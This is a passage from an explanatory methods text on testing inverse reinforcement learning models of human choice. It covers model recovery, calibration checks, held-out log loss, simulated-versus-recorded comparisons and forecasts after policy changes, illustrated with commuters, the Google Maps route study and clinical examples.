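The trees model and the bakery model of the driver who prefers road A predict the same trips on the original roads, so the winner is a coin toss. Parameter recovery would not reveal this, because each model can recover its own weight. Now add ten mornings after the council diverts road A away from the bakery. For simplicity, hold the weight at 2 in both models. The shares of wins are then:

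| Who generated the trips | Trees model wins | Bakery model wins |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who likes the trees | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| A driver who likes the bakery | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The analyst with real trips wants to know the reverse: how likely the winning model is to have generated the data. If both models were equally plausible beforehand and the trees model wins, there is a 94% chance that it is the right one of the two.

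The two directions can differ far more than this. Wilson and Collins compared five models on their slot machine task, choosing the winner with a score that penalises extra parameters. The random model always won on data from people who pressed buttons at random, but when it won, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%. Noisy data from the other models often looked random too. The most complex model won only 30% of the time on its own data, but when it won, the probability that it had generated the data was 97%. Some studies, such as *The value of confidence*, report both directions.

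The result also depends on how noisy the simulated people are. When Wilson and Collins made their simulated people more consistent, the models became much easier to tell apart. An analyst could make any set of models look distinguishable by simulating people who rarely make mistakes, so the noise level should match the fitted range too.

### Checking Bayesian fits

A Bayesian fit returns a posterior, which is the prior after updating on the data. An analyst who reports a 95% interval from it also needs to know that the program calculated the posterior correctly. A test on one simulated driver can't show this, because a correct program can miss the true weight badly on an unlucky dataset, and a faulty one that produces very wide intervals will nearly always include it.

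Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) use many simulated datasets in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. For each dataset, the analyst draws a true weight from the prior, simulates trips using that weight, fits the model and draws, say, 99 weights from the posterior. The analyst then counts how many of the 99 are below the true weight. If the computation is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so 2,000 simulated drivers should produce each count about 20 times.

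The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. If the posteriors are too wide, the true weight falls near the middle too often and the histogram has a hump. If they are too narrow, the histogram is U-shaped. If they are systematically too low, high counts are too common.

This version would pass a program that ignores the trips and returns the prior, because the true weight and the 99 others would all come from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by also ranking the weights by the likelihood they give the data. If the program had ignored the trips, the true weight would explain them better than most of the 99 do, and the counts would cluster at the high end.

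A simpler version checks how often intervals of each width contain the true value. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) did this for a neural network that estimates the parameters of people's movements. The intervals became more accurate when the researchers trained the network on 30,000 simulations instead of 3,000.

A program can be calibrated without being precise. If the recorded situations never varied a feature, the correct posterior for that feature's weight is as wide as the prior, and a program that returns this posterior should pass a calibration test. Analysts therefore also need to test parameter recovery.

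### Simulated people obey the model

Wilson and Collins call even successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the processes behind real behaviour are probably much more complex than any model. To demonstrate the problem, they simulated people biased towards the option on one side. When they fitted a model without the bias, they recovered the speed of learning and the consistency of choice poorly. They recovered both much better after adding the bias to the model. Analysts can run the same kind of test for any departure they think of, but real people may also depart from the choice model in ways they don't think of.

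Passing this test shows that the method could find such weights if the model were true. It provides no evidence that the model is true, and neither does simulation-based calibration. An analyst who believes drivers choose road A for its trees can simulate 1,000 drivers who like trees, recover their weights almost perfectly, and then fit a precise weight on trees to a driver who takes road A only for the bakery.

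## Predicting behaviour kept out of the fit

Once the method has recovered known weights from simulated drivers, the analyst can try it on real ones. He fits the reward to some of the recorded trips and scores how well it predicts the rest, which are held out. This directly tests whether the reward predicts behaviour while the roads and prices stay the same.

### Choosing what to hold out

The meaning of the score depends on how the held-out trips relate to the fitted ones. Holding out each driver's later trips shows how well the reward predicts what the same people do next. Holding out all of some drivers' trips tests it on new drivers, and holding out a whole town tests it on new drivers and new roads together. In intensive care, the analyst could likewise hold out a clinician's later shifts, some of the clinicians, or an entire hospital.

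If the analyst holds out a random fifth of the trips, nearly every driver will have trips on both sides of the split, and someone who drives the same way to work each day will have almost identical trips on both. A flexible model can then score well by learning each driver's habits, which the analyst may mistake for knowledge of drivers in general.

Suppose half of a town's drivers take the motorway on 90% of mornings and the other half take it on 10%. If an analyst knows nothing about a driver, his best estimate of the probability that she takes the motorway is 0.5. After seeing her take it once, he can raise that estimate to 0.82, and after many mornings he will know which group she belongs to.

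In *Model fit vs prediction performance*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026) use a similar example and then measure the effect on 11,022 trips by 373 people, whose phones recorded whether they went by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. They held out a fifth of the people at a time, along with the last four trips of everyone else. One of their models gave everyone the same weights, and another let the weights vary between people. The second fitted far better, with a log-likelihood 986 points higher. But on the trips of the held-out people, it gave the chosen mode an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the simpler model.

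The order reversed when the models could use a person's own history. On the last four trips of people already in the sample, the average probability under the varying-weights model rose from 0.735 to 0.857, while the simpler model, which cannot use that history, stayed at 0.774. For new people, using three trips to predict the fourth raised the probability from 0.725 to 0.815. A navigation company that stores its users' histories should therefore test on their later trips, but a planner predicting for residents outside the sample should hold out every trip made by some of the people.

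The analyst also must make modelling decisions without looking at the held-out trips. If he tries twenty sets of features and reports the best held-out score, he has in effect fitted those trips too. The usual remedy is to make these decisions using a third set of data, separate from the fitting and held-out sets. Hess and van Cranenburgh acknowledge a mild version of this problem. They used the full sample to choose the number of traveller types in some of their models, so the held-out people influenced that number, though not the fitted weights.

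### Scoring the probabilities

The standard score is the average log loss per decision:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)$$

Here *M* is the number of held-out decisions and *a*ⱼ is what the person did in situation *s*ⱼ. Lower values are better, and the unit is the nat. The loss for a decision is 0 if the model gave the chosen action a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave a probability of 0.01.

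Many studies instead report accuracy, which is how often the person chose the model's top-ranked option. Accuracy can hide poor probabilities. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 80 of 100 held-out mornings, and three models give it probabilities of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.99. All three rank the motorway first, so each has an accuracy of 80%. Their losses are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.93, and the last is worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Multiplying every reward weight by ten can produce such overconfidence without changing which route ranks first.

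Route overlap is even more forgiving. A common version divides the number of road segments that the predicted and recorded routes share by the number that appear in either. Suppose two 20-segment routes to work share 18 segments and differ only in whether they cross a toll bridge. A model that gets the toll decision wrong every day still has an overlap of 18/22, or 82%, although that decision is the only one that reveals anything about the driver's dislike of tolls.

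Hess and van Cranenburgh report the average probability of the chosen option because it is easy to read, but this measure favours overconfident models. If people take the motorway 70% of the time, a model that correctly predicts 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that gives the motorway a probability of 1 scores 0.70. Under the log loss, the correct probabilities always do best on average.

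But a few very poor predictions can dominate the average log loss. When Hess and van Cranenburgh added sex, age and income to their models, the models assigned probabilities below one in a million to the modes chosen by a handful of held-out people with an unusual combination of these traits. In the fifth of the data containing those people, the average loss rose by 0.75 for the simpler model and by 2.27 for the varying-weights model. In the other four fifths, it changed by about 0.01. An analyst should therefore check the individual losses as well as their average.

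### A floor and a ceiling

A loss of 0.70 is hard to interpret on its own, because some decisions are much harder to predict than others. The analyst needs to compare it with the loss from a baseline, such as random choice or a simple rule, and with the best achievable loss, which the analyst can estimate by training a flexible imitation model on the same trips.

With four routes to choose from, random choice costs log 4, or 1.386 nats per decision. If the imitation model's loss is 0.60 and the reward model's is 0.70, the reward model closes this share of the gap:

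$$\frac{1.386-0.70}{1.386-0.60}=0.87$$

Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed this kind of ratio as a measure for economic models and called it completeness.

Almost any model looks complete when the baseline is weak. In intensive care, a clinician might raise, lower or keep the dose of a drug each hour, and keep it 95% of the time. Choosing at random among the three gives an average log loss of 1.10 nats. A simple rule that predicts each action at its usual frequency, with the remaining 5% split equally between raising and lowering, gives 0.233. If the imitation model reaches 0.18 and the reward model 0.22, the reward model closes 96% of the gap between random choice and the imitation model, but only 25% of the gap between the simple rule and the imitation model. The second figure is better evidence of whether the reward has captured anything about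 treatment.

The ceiling depends on the quality of the imitation model. In the four-route example, a better imitation model with a loss of 0.50 would lower the share from 87% to 77%. On a small dataset, the reward model may even predict better than the imitation model. The share then exceeds 100%, which only means that the imitation model wasn't a true ceiling. Both models should also have the same information. If only the imitation model has weather data, part of the gap may be due to the weather.

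If the reward model falls clearly short of the ceiling, the behaviour contains a predictable pattern that the model misses. The score doesn't show whether a feature is missing, the dynamics are wrong, or people don't choose according to the softmax formula. The score also needs a confidence interval, and since one driver's trips resemble each other, the analyst should compute it by resampling whole drivers instead of single trips.

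### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Route prediction has been a standard test for IRL since 2008, when Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL. They fitted it to GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and scored it on trips kept out of the fit.

The largest test of this kind is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. The researchers took trips from a period of two weeks and split them by date, half for fitting and half for evaluation. They compared the route with the highest inferred reward against two floors, the fastest route and the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the results were:

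| How the route was chosen | Recorded routes matched exactly | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Highest inferred reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The study's headline figure, a 16–24% improvement in route quality, is the relative increase in exact matches over the hand-tuned penalties. For driving, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which is about 7 percentage points, or a 16% relative increase. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a 24% relative increase, in a smaller set of cities. Measured by overlap, the improvement for driving is only about 4%. None of these figures measures how much better off the drivers were, or how close the inferred reward is to their actual preferences.

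The study has no imitation model to estimate how many of the routes were predictable, so 49.6% could be close to the best possible result or far below it. The researchers had a practical reason to avoid learning a policy directly, since the app would have to run it at every step of every requested route.

Because the trips were split by date, accurate predictions may also partly reflect habit. Commuters probably made many of the same trips in both weeks, and the largest model had a separate weight for every stretch of road. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers may simply have accepted the route it suggested.

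Accuracy and log loss can rank reward models differently. In nine test cities, a model with one weight per road matched 49.2% of driving routes exactly, while a neural network that used road features matched 45.4%. But the first model had a log loss of 26.7, and the neural network had a log loss of 3.7. If these are averages per trip, the first model typically gave the recorded route a probability about ten billion times lower than the neural network did. This difference matters to a planner who wants to know how traffic will divide between several routes, but not to an app that only shows the top route.

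The researchers also tested each region's reward in other regions, where it did worse. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences, but local differences in map data quality could also produce a drop.

### Predictions without a held-out test

Some studies use the word "prediction" for something other than a test on held-out data. Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 1,026 patients' courses of appointments at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. The clinic booked each appointment in person or by video, and the researchers used the record of bookings and attendance to infer how much patients wanted each type. Their predictions are ratios calculated from the fitted model, such as the probability of missing a video appointment divided by the probability of missing one in person. They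 did not report a score on held-out patients.

The inferred weights were −0.71 for video and −0.76 for in-person appointments, which they read as a general preference for video. Yet the same model predicted that patients would miss video appointments slightly more often, with a ratio of 1.023. They acknowledge that this contradicts an earlier analysis of the same data. They calculated the interval for the ratio, 1.020 to 1.026, by refitting the model to resampled patients. Its narrowness shows that the estimate is stable, but not that the prediction is right, because a badly wrong model can give the same answer every time.

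A held-out test could also have settled a disagreement about the size of the effects. The ratios from the IRL model lay between 0.997 and 1.193, while a logistic regression on the same data, which ignores future appointments, gave odds ratios from 0.32 to 4.66. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that effects may shrink when a model treats patients as planning ahead. The IRL model may instead miss real differences between patients, especially since clinic experts estimated its dynamics by judgement and the researchers restricted every weight to between −1 and 1. Fitting both models to 80% of the patients and comparing their losses on the other 20% would show which predicts attendance better.

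### Different models with similar scores

Even a proper held-out comparison often fails to distinguish between models that describe people differently. The Google Maps researchers compared three accounts of how drivers plan. In the first, a driver judges each turn by the best route that follows it. In the second, she takes every possible route into account. In the third, the researchers' own method, she considers every route for a limited number of steps and only the best one after that. With the same large reward model, these matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of driving routes in the nine cities. The third method's lead of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that people may really plan that way, especially since the threshold for significance was *p* < 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05.

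The models can agree on predictions and still disagree about what is good for drivers. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, used 1,832 GPS-recorded trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge. They compared a standard softmax route model with one in which drivers dislike junctions with many exits, and with a third that corrects for overlapping routes. In 20 random splits, they fitted each model to 80% of the trips and tested it on 20%, and they concluded that the three predicted about equally well. (The third had fitted the full set of trips clearly better, with a loss of 4.87 against 5.65 and 5.63. It is odd for this advantage to disappear on held-out trips, since a model with three weights has little room to overfit.)

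Now suppose the council wants to add a third exit to a junction that has two, and congestion isn't an issue. In the standard model an extra option can never leave drivers worse off. In the model with a dislike of choice, the new road helps only if enough drivers use it. Knies and colleagues derive the condition, which for this junction is

$$P(\text{new road})>1-\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{\kappa}$$

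where *P* is the probability that a driver at the junction takes the new road and *κ* is the strength of the dislike. Their estimates of *κ* range from 0.20 to 0.62 depending on what else is in the model. The new road would then make drivers worse off unless more than about 8% of them took it at the lower estimate, or 22% at the higher one. A planner could get opposite advice from two models that he cannot tell apart by their held-out scores.

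### From good predictions to a correct reward

An imitation model can predict as well as a reward model, and Rawat and Rust point out that it doesn't need to assume people's actions are optimal. Its log-policy reward would get exactly the same score, as would every other observationally equivalent reward, so we can't tell from held-out trips on the original roads whether the driver likes the trees or the bakery.

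Weights can also improve predictions for reasons that have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map data used in the Google Maps study wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The resulting penalty sent the predicted route on a long detour that drivers didn't take. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the penalty and improved the predictions.

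Habits and circumstances can look like tastes too. Hess and van Cranenburgh fitted the same varying-weights model twice, once to each person's whole series of trips and once to each trip separately. The first fit implied that people differ greatly in how much they like the bus (a standard deviation of 2.68), and the second that they hardly differ (0.02). The second predicted new people's trips better, but Hess and van Cranenburgh warn against reading either number as a direct measure of how much tastes differ. People may keep using the same mode because they like it, or because they drove to work and have to drive the car home.

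A defender of the inferred reward can reply that its small size counts in its favour. If two weights, on minutes and tolls, close 87% of the gap to an imitation model with 100,000 parameters, then minutes and tolls probably have something to do with how people choose. A reward also covers more cases with fewer numbers. On a network with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 entries to cover every destination, while a table of choice probabilities needs 3,000 for each destination, or 3 million in all. The analyst can test this advantage by holding out all the trips to some destinations. If the reward still predicts those trips well, it has captured something that a record of past turns does not contain.

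This is good evidence that the model has found a real regularity, but it doesn't single out one reward. The trees model and the bakery model have one weight each, so neither is simpler. At least when there is no discounting and each turn has a certain outcome, adding destinations doesn't remove the ambiguity from reward shaping either, because shaping changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount. And minutes may predict well only because they correlate with something else, such as the number of traffic lights.

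The argument is also weaker for large reward models. In the nine test cities, a linear reward built from road features achieved only 37% of the full model's improvement in exact matches over the hand-tuned penalties. Most of the rest came from giving every road its own weight. Worldwide, the linear version has about 3,900 weights and the full one about 360 million. The model behind the headline figure is therefore not a compact explanation of what drivers want.

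## Comparing simulated behaviour with the recorded behaviour

A held-out score measures how well the model predicts individual decisions in situations that recorded drivers reached, so it doesn't show what trips the model would produce on its own. To see those trips, the analyst can simulate drivers who follow the fitted reward from home to work, then compare their trips with the recorded ones. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check.

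### From fitted weights to simulated trips

The analyst draws one set of weights from the posterior, solves for the policy, simulates a dataset with as many drivers and trips as the real one, and calculates a few summary statistics, such as how often drivers change route. After repeating this at least a thousand times, the analyst checks where the recorded value of each statistic falls among the simulated values. If the simulated drivers changed route more often than the real drivers in 998 of 1,000 datasets, the model overestimates how often people change route.

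*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a fixed rule to decide whether simulations reproduce the recorded behaviour. The researchers simulated 2,000 datasets and compared them with the recorded data on three statistics, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how often people chose to work, how often they switched, and their mean payoff. They counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages were within 0.05 of the recorded one, as not reproduced if fewer than 2.5% were, and as undecided otherwise.

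A margin like this prevents a model from being rejected over a trivial difference just because the dataset is large, but the margin has to suit the statistic. If real drivers make a U-turn on 1% of trips and simulated drivers on 5%, the model passes because the difference is only four percentage points, even though simulated drivers make U-turns five times as often.

Some studies simulate from the best-fitting values instead of the posterior, as *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) did with 100 datasets per participant. This ignores uncertainty about the weights, so the simulated values vary too little and the check rejects models somewhat too often.

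### What single decisions hide

Suppose real drivers take a wrong turn at 1% of junctions and the model predicts 2%. The error adds only about 0.003 nats per decision to the log loss, which is easy to overlook. But on a commute with 40 junctions, 33% of recorded trips and 55% of simulated trips contain a wrong turn. A simulated driver who has left the usual route is also on roads that few recorded trips cover, so the model's next errors may be larger.

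Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, distinguish a model's ability to predict recorded choices from its ability to generate similar ones. They illustrate the difference with the rule that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which predicts better than chance but cannot simulate a year of weather without observations.

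Palminteri and colleagues illustrate the point with synthetic data. Simulated learners choose between two symbols, one of which gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the symbols swap roles after 15 choices. One candidate model tends to repeat its last choice and ignores the rewards. The other tends to stay after a win and switch after a loss. The repetition model gave the choices the higher likelihood, yet when it was simulated from scratch, it could not track which symbol was rewarded more often. The likelihood did not reveal this because it was calculated using each learner's actual previous choice, which already reflected what the learner had learned. A route model with "the road she took yesterday" as a feature could get a misleadingly high likelihood for the same reason.

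### Statistics that cannot fail

Some statistics will match however wrong the reward is. Consider trips between one home and one office, with *μ* = 1, no discounting and certain outcomes. The softmax model then makes the probability of a trip *τ* proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_k\theta_kF_k(\tau)-\log\sum_{\tau'}\exp\Big\{\sum_k\theta_kF_k(\tau')\Big\}$$

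Here *F*ₖ(*τ*) is the total of feature *k* over the trip, such as its length in minutes, and the last sum covers every possible trip. Differentiating with respect to one weight and averaging over the *N* recorded trips gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{\partial\log L}{\partial\theta_k}=\bar F_k-E_\theta[F_k]$$

which is the recorded average of the feature minus its average in simulated trips. Rawat and Rust give the general version, with discounting and uncertain outcomes. At the best fit the gradient is zero, which is why fitting makes the two averages agree even if the drivers chose their routes for the bakeries. In a Bayesian fit the match is only approximate, because the prior pulls on the weights and the draws scatter.

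When a reward is fitted by matching the demonstrator's average feature values, adding features leaves fewer statistics to test. For example, a reward with a separate weight for every road reproduces the average traffic on every road. Adversarial methods train the policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, so they aim to match how often each action occurs in each situation.

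Rewards that researchers write by hand raise a related problem. Rawat and Rust describe a 2021 study in which Remonda and colleagues rewarded racing agents for fast laps. The agents matched human speed but used fundamentally different control patterns. The control patterns were the more informative comparison because the researchers had rewarded speed.

A useful check therefore needs statistics that the reward was not fitted to match. For drivers, these could be how long they stay on one road, when they take a detour, how often they make U-turns, or how much they differ from one another. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) suggests the largest value in the data and the autocorrelation, which measures how similar successive values are.

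Simulated and recorded behaviour can also be compared by running the same analysis on both. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* used a regression to measure how a partner's actions and rewards influenced 74 participants. It then ran the same regression on choices simulated from its model, repeating the procedure 500 times, to see whether the same effects appeared.

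### Drivers who rarely switch

Suppose a town has 20 drivers with 50 recorded mornings each. Ten drivers take road A on 95% of trips and the other ten on 5%, each choosing independently every morning. Road A's overall share is 50%, so an analyst who fits one reward to all the drivers gets a model that assigns both roads the same reward and reproduces that share exactly.

It also predicts that a driver switches roads between successive trips half the time. The recorded rate, for both kinds of driver, is

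$$2\times0.95\times0.05=0.095$$

In about 95% of the simulated datasets, the switching rate is between 47% and 53%, far above the recorded 9.5%. A held-out test might not have revealed this mismatch. If the analyst tests on new drivers with a single trip from each, the pooled model gets a log loss of 0.69, and no model can get a lower one without more information about those drivers.

The failure shows that drivers are more persistent than the model, but not why. The analyst could give everyone the same habit of repeating yesterday's road with probability 0.905. Or he could fit two groups, one that values road A at 2.94 more than road B and one that values it at 2.94 less. Either repair gives the right average and the right switching rate, but they differ in how much the simulated drivers vary:

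| | Share of trips on road A | Switching rate | Standard deviation of individual drivers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trips | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| Pooled model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Shared habit | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| Two groups | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.45 |

A driver with the habit spends about ten mornings at a time on each road, and over 50 mornings her share on either road often ends up well away from both 5% and 95%. Almost none of the real drivers have shares like that, so the analyst should prefer the two-group explanation. The 2.94 may still reflect the drivers' circumstances rather than a taste for the road.

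### Checks on people and animals

Palminteri and colleagues argue that a model should be rejected if it cannot generate the behaviour it is supposed to explain, however well it scores against rival models. Up to 82% of the modelling studies they surveyed reported no simulations.

One of their human examples is a 2016 study by Drugowitsch and colleagues, in which people categorised sequences of up to 16 images. If people made errors when selecting a response, their choices should be equally variable for short and long sequences, whereas if they made errors while combining the images, variability should grow with length. Variability did grow, which ruled out the first account. But that model had also scored worse, as had the rejected model in their other human example, so the simulations explained the ranking without changing it. All their examples of a better-scoring model failing use synthetic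 data.

Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task*, tested three models of a task in which people draw cards from decks that differ in their wins and losses. They searched each model's entire parameter range instead of simulating only from fitted values, so refitting could not fix the failures they found. One model could not produce people's sensitivity to how often a deck loses. The other two could not produce a strong preference for the bad decks combined with frequent switching.

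More often, the best-scoring model fails in part. In *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, the best-scoring model predicted a median of about 76% of people's first-stage choices in a two-stage task, but in simulation it repeated earlier choices less often than people did. In *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, the best-fitting model likewise switched slightly too often. Both models erred in the same direction as the pooled route model, though much less severely, and in both studies the researchers concluded that the model still reproduced the main patterns. Two studies are not enough to show that such models generally underestimate persistence.

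Averages can also hide a few people the model describes badly. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, the simulated average learning curve stayed well within the error bounds of the real one, but about three participants varied their first five to ten choices more than the model predicted.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) applied IRL to 26 recordings of ten guppies crossing a tank towards a shaded corner. The inferred costs suggest the fish cared more about moving with the group than about heading for shelter. The study provides animations of one recorded experiment alongside simulated trajectories as a check on realism.

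Animations can reveal gross errors, but a numerical comparison would be a stricter test. The recorded tracks lasted 2 to 28.5 seconds, so the researchers could check whether simulated groups reach the corner in similar times. They could also compare the distances between neighbouring fish, because the model's situations contain only directions and simulated fish might drift apart while staying perfectly aligned.

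*Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025), which uses ordinary reinforcement learning, shows what such a comparison could look like. The researchers compared the distributions of simulated path lengths and durations with the recorded ones, and used an imitation model as a baseline. Their simulated paths tended to be closer to the real paths than the imitation model's, but all the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

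### Choosing the statistics and reusing the data

The result of this comparison depends on which statistics the analyst chooses. Even a correct model has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests at the 5% level, and a bad model can pass if the analyst tests only the statistics he expects to match.

In a second synthetic example from Palminteri and colleagues, an analyst could reject either of two models, depending on which behaviour they plotted. A model that learns from payoffs reproduced how the simulated learners responded when the symbols swapped, while a model based on recent choices did not. But the learning model did not reproduce how strongly successive choices depended on each other, and it had the lower likelihood.

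Palminteri and colleagues recommend choosing the effect of interest first, designing the experiment around it, and confirming by simulation that the rival models differ on it. An analyst with existing GPS records can't redesign the experiment, but can choose statistics to suit the intended use. A planner needs to know how traffic divides at rush hour, and a fiction platform needs to know how many readers stop at each paywall. The analyst can also publish the list of statistics in advance. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* preregistered a check with 500 datasets simulated from group-level parameters, then used 8,000 per person and disclosed the change, so readers can at least judge it.

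The other objection is that the analyst uses the same trips to fit the weights and to test them. Fitting pulls the simulated behaviour towards the recorded behaviour, most strongly for the feature averages, which match. This makes the test too easy to pass, but a failure still counts against the model. The pooled model failed to reproduce the switching rate even in the trips the analyst had fitted it to.

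A match between simulated and recorded behaviour is more convincing if the researcher fits the reward to some drivers and simulates the others, but this leaves less data for each step. Alternatively, the researcher can simulate many datasets from the fitted model, refit the model to each one and repeat the comparison. This shows how large a mismatch to expect when the model is correct, but every repetition requires another fit.

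### Interpreting failures and passes

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that when simulated behaviour doesn't match the recorded behaviour, either the inference or the simulator could be at fault. In intensive care, the simulator includes a model of how patients respond to treatment. If simulated clinicians give less fluid than real ones, the reward may be wrong, or the simulated patients may recover too easily. To investigate, the analyst can use the recorded patient states and simulate only the next treatment each hour. If the simulated treatments then match the recorded ones, that suggests the patient model is at fault.

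A pass can be misleading too. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out that a program might pass perfectly after wrongly collapsing the posterior to the single best-fitting value, so the check doesn't validate the reported uncertainty. It also recommends simulating from the prior for comparison. If the prior alone reproduces a statistic, a match on it shows little about what the analyst learned from the trips.

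Simulated trips on the original roads also cannot distinguish a reward for the trees from a reward for the bakery, and an imitation model can reproduce the recorded behaviour without using a reward. Musslick (2025) accepts that an opaque simulator can be a valuable synthetic participant even if it explains nothing.

Simulated behaviour can look right when the inferred reward is wrong, even if the policies differ. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used tasks with a known true reward and plotted 500 simulated trajectories for each combination of task and model. One model's trajectories were almost indistinguishable from a neural network's, but that model scored only mediocrely under the true reward. An analyst studying real drivers could make the same plots but could not calculate the score, because the drivers' true reward is unknown.

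## Predicting behaviour after the environment or the rules change

The analyst cannot determine from any test on the original roads whether the driver likes the trees or the bakery, so he needs to observe the driver after something changes. In a transfer test, he fits a reward to behaviour from before a change, uses it to forecast behaviour afterwards, and compares the forecast with what people do.

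### Making the forecast

Suppose the council will put a €1 toll on road A in March. The analyst fits the driver's weights to her trips up to the end of February. To forecast March, he adds the toll to the features of road A, leaves the weights alone and solves for *Q* again. On a larger network, the toll also lowers the value of every earlier turn that leads to road A, so lowering the value of road A alone wouldn't be enough. The new *Q* gives new choice probabilities, which he writes down before he sees any March trips. In April he scores them against those trips with the log loss, as he would in a held-out test.

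Writing the forecast down in advance helps prevent bias in the test. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2017) test forecasts of school choice in Boston that they had published before families chose under new rules. They point out that this stopped them from fitting several models and reporting only the one that matched, and kept news about the outcome from unconsciously influencing their modelling decisions.

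Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin's formal argument for a similar precaution. In their argument, a policymaker rewards modellers for how well their models fit the data, which tempts the modellers to tune their models to it. In a numerical example, the policymaker does best by withholding half the data, so that the modellers see only people who took part in a programme or only people who didn't.

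The forecast assumes that the reward weights, the noise level *μ*, the discount factor and the mix of people observed all stay the same. If the toll pushes the most cost-conscious drivers onto the bus, the remaining drivers will mind tolls less on average, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Other things will change too, and the analyst has to forecast them separately. The toll will push some traffic onto road B, which changes the travel times on both roads and therefore the choices. The number of commuters may also grow. A forecast can fail for these reasons even if the reward is right. To check, the analyst can repeat the calculation with the actual travel times and the old weights. If the error mostly disappears, it came from the traffic forecast.

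### Ten mornings after the diversion

After the council diverts road A to junction Y, the bakery reward (reward 1) predicts that the driver will take road A with probability 0.50, and the trees reward (reward 2) predicts 0.881. Say she now takes it half the time. The average advantage of reward 1 in log-likelihood is then

$$\log 0.5-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log 0.881+\log 0.119\right)=0.434$$

nats per trip. Over ten trips this adds up to 4.34, and *e* to the power 4.34 is about 77. An analyst who started out thinking that the two rewards were equally plausible would now typically favour the bakery by 77 to 1. Before the diversion, both rewards gave every trip the same probability, so the advantage per trip was exactly zero and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1 after ten thousand trips.

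Ten trips can still mislead. If she takes road A on exactly five of the ten mornings, the odds are 77 to 1 against the trees, and each further morning on road A divides them by 7.4. At seven mornings the odds are 1.4 to 1, and at eight they favour the trees by about 5 to 1. An indifferent driver has about a 5% chance of taking road A on eight or more of the ten mornings. With twenty trips, the typical odds against the trees rise to nearly 6,000 to 1.

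These odds compare only two rewards. Under a third reward, with a weight of 1 on both the trees and the bakery, the driver would take road A with probability 0.731 after the diversion. If the driver actually takes it half the time, each trip adds an average of only 0.12 nats of evidence for the bakery reward over this third one, so the analyst would need about 36 trips to reach odds of 77 to 1.

The result would also be harder to interpret if she kept taking road A on 88% of mornings. This would be strong evidence against the bakery explanation, but it would not show whether she takes road A out of habit or because she loves the trees. To distinguish between these, the analyst would need a different change, such as the council felling the trees.

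### Forecasts to beat

An accurate forecast is weak evidence if any sensible method would have made it. The analyst should therefore also record the forecasts made by assuming that behaviour will not change, by applying a simple rule such as "everyone takes the cheapest route", and by using an imitation model.

An imitation model based only on how often the driver makes each turn will still predict 0.881 however the council changes the road ahead. A better imitation model can take travel times and tolls as inputs. If tolls varied in the past, it can learn how drivers respond to them and predict the effect of a new toll without inferring a reward. Rawat and Rust also accept that models that don't represent preferences can predict the effects of some new policies if past policies varied enough.

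In one of Todd and Wolpin's examples, past behaviour alone is enough to predict the effect of a programme that has never existed. A government plans to pay a benefit *b* to single mothers who don't work. A mother has other income *y* and could earn a wage *w*. Let *L* be 1 if she stays at home and 0 if she works. Under the programme, the amount she can spend is

$$C=y+w(1-L)+bL=(y+b)+(w-b)(1-L)$$

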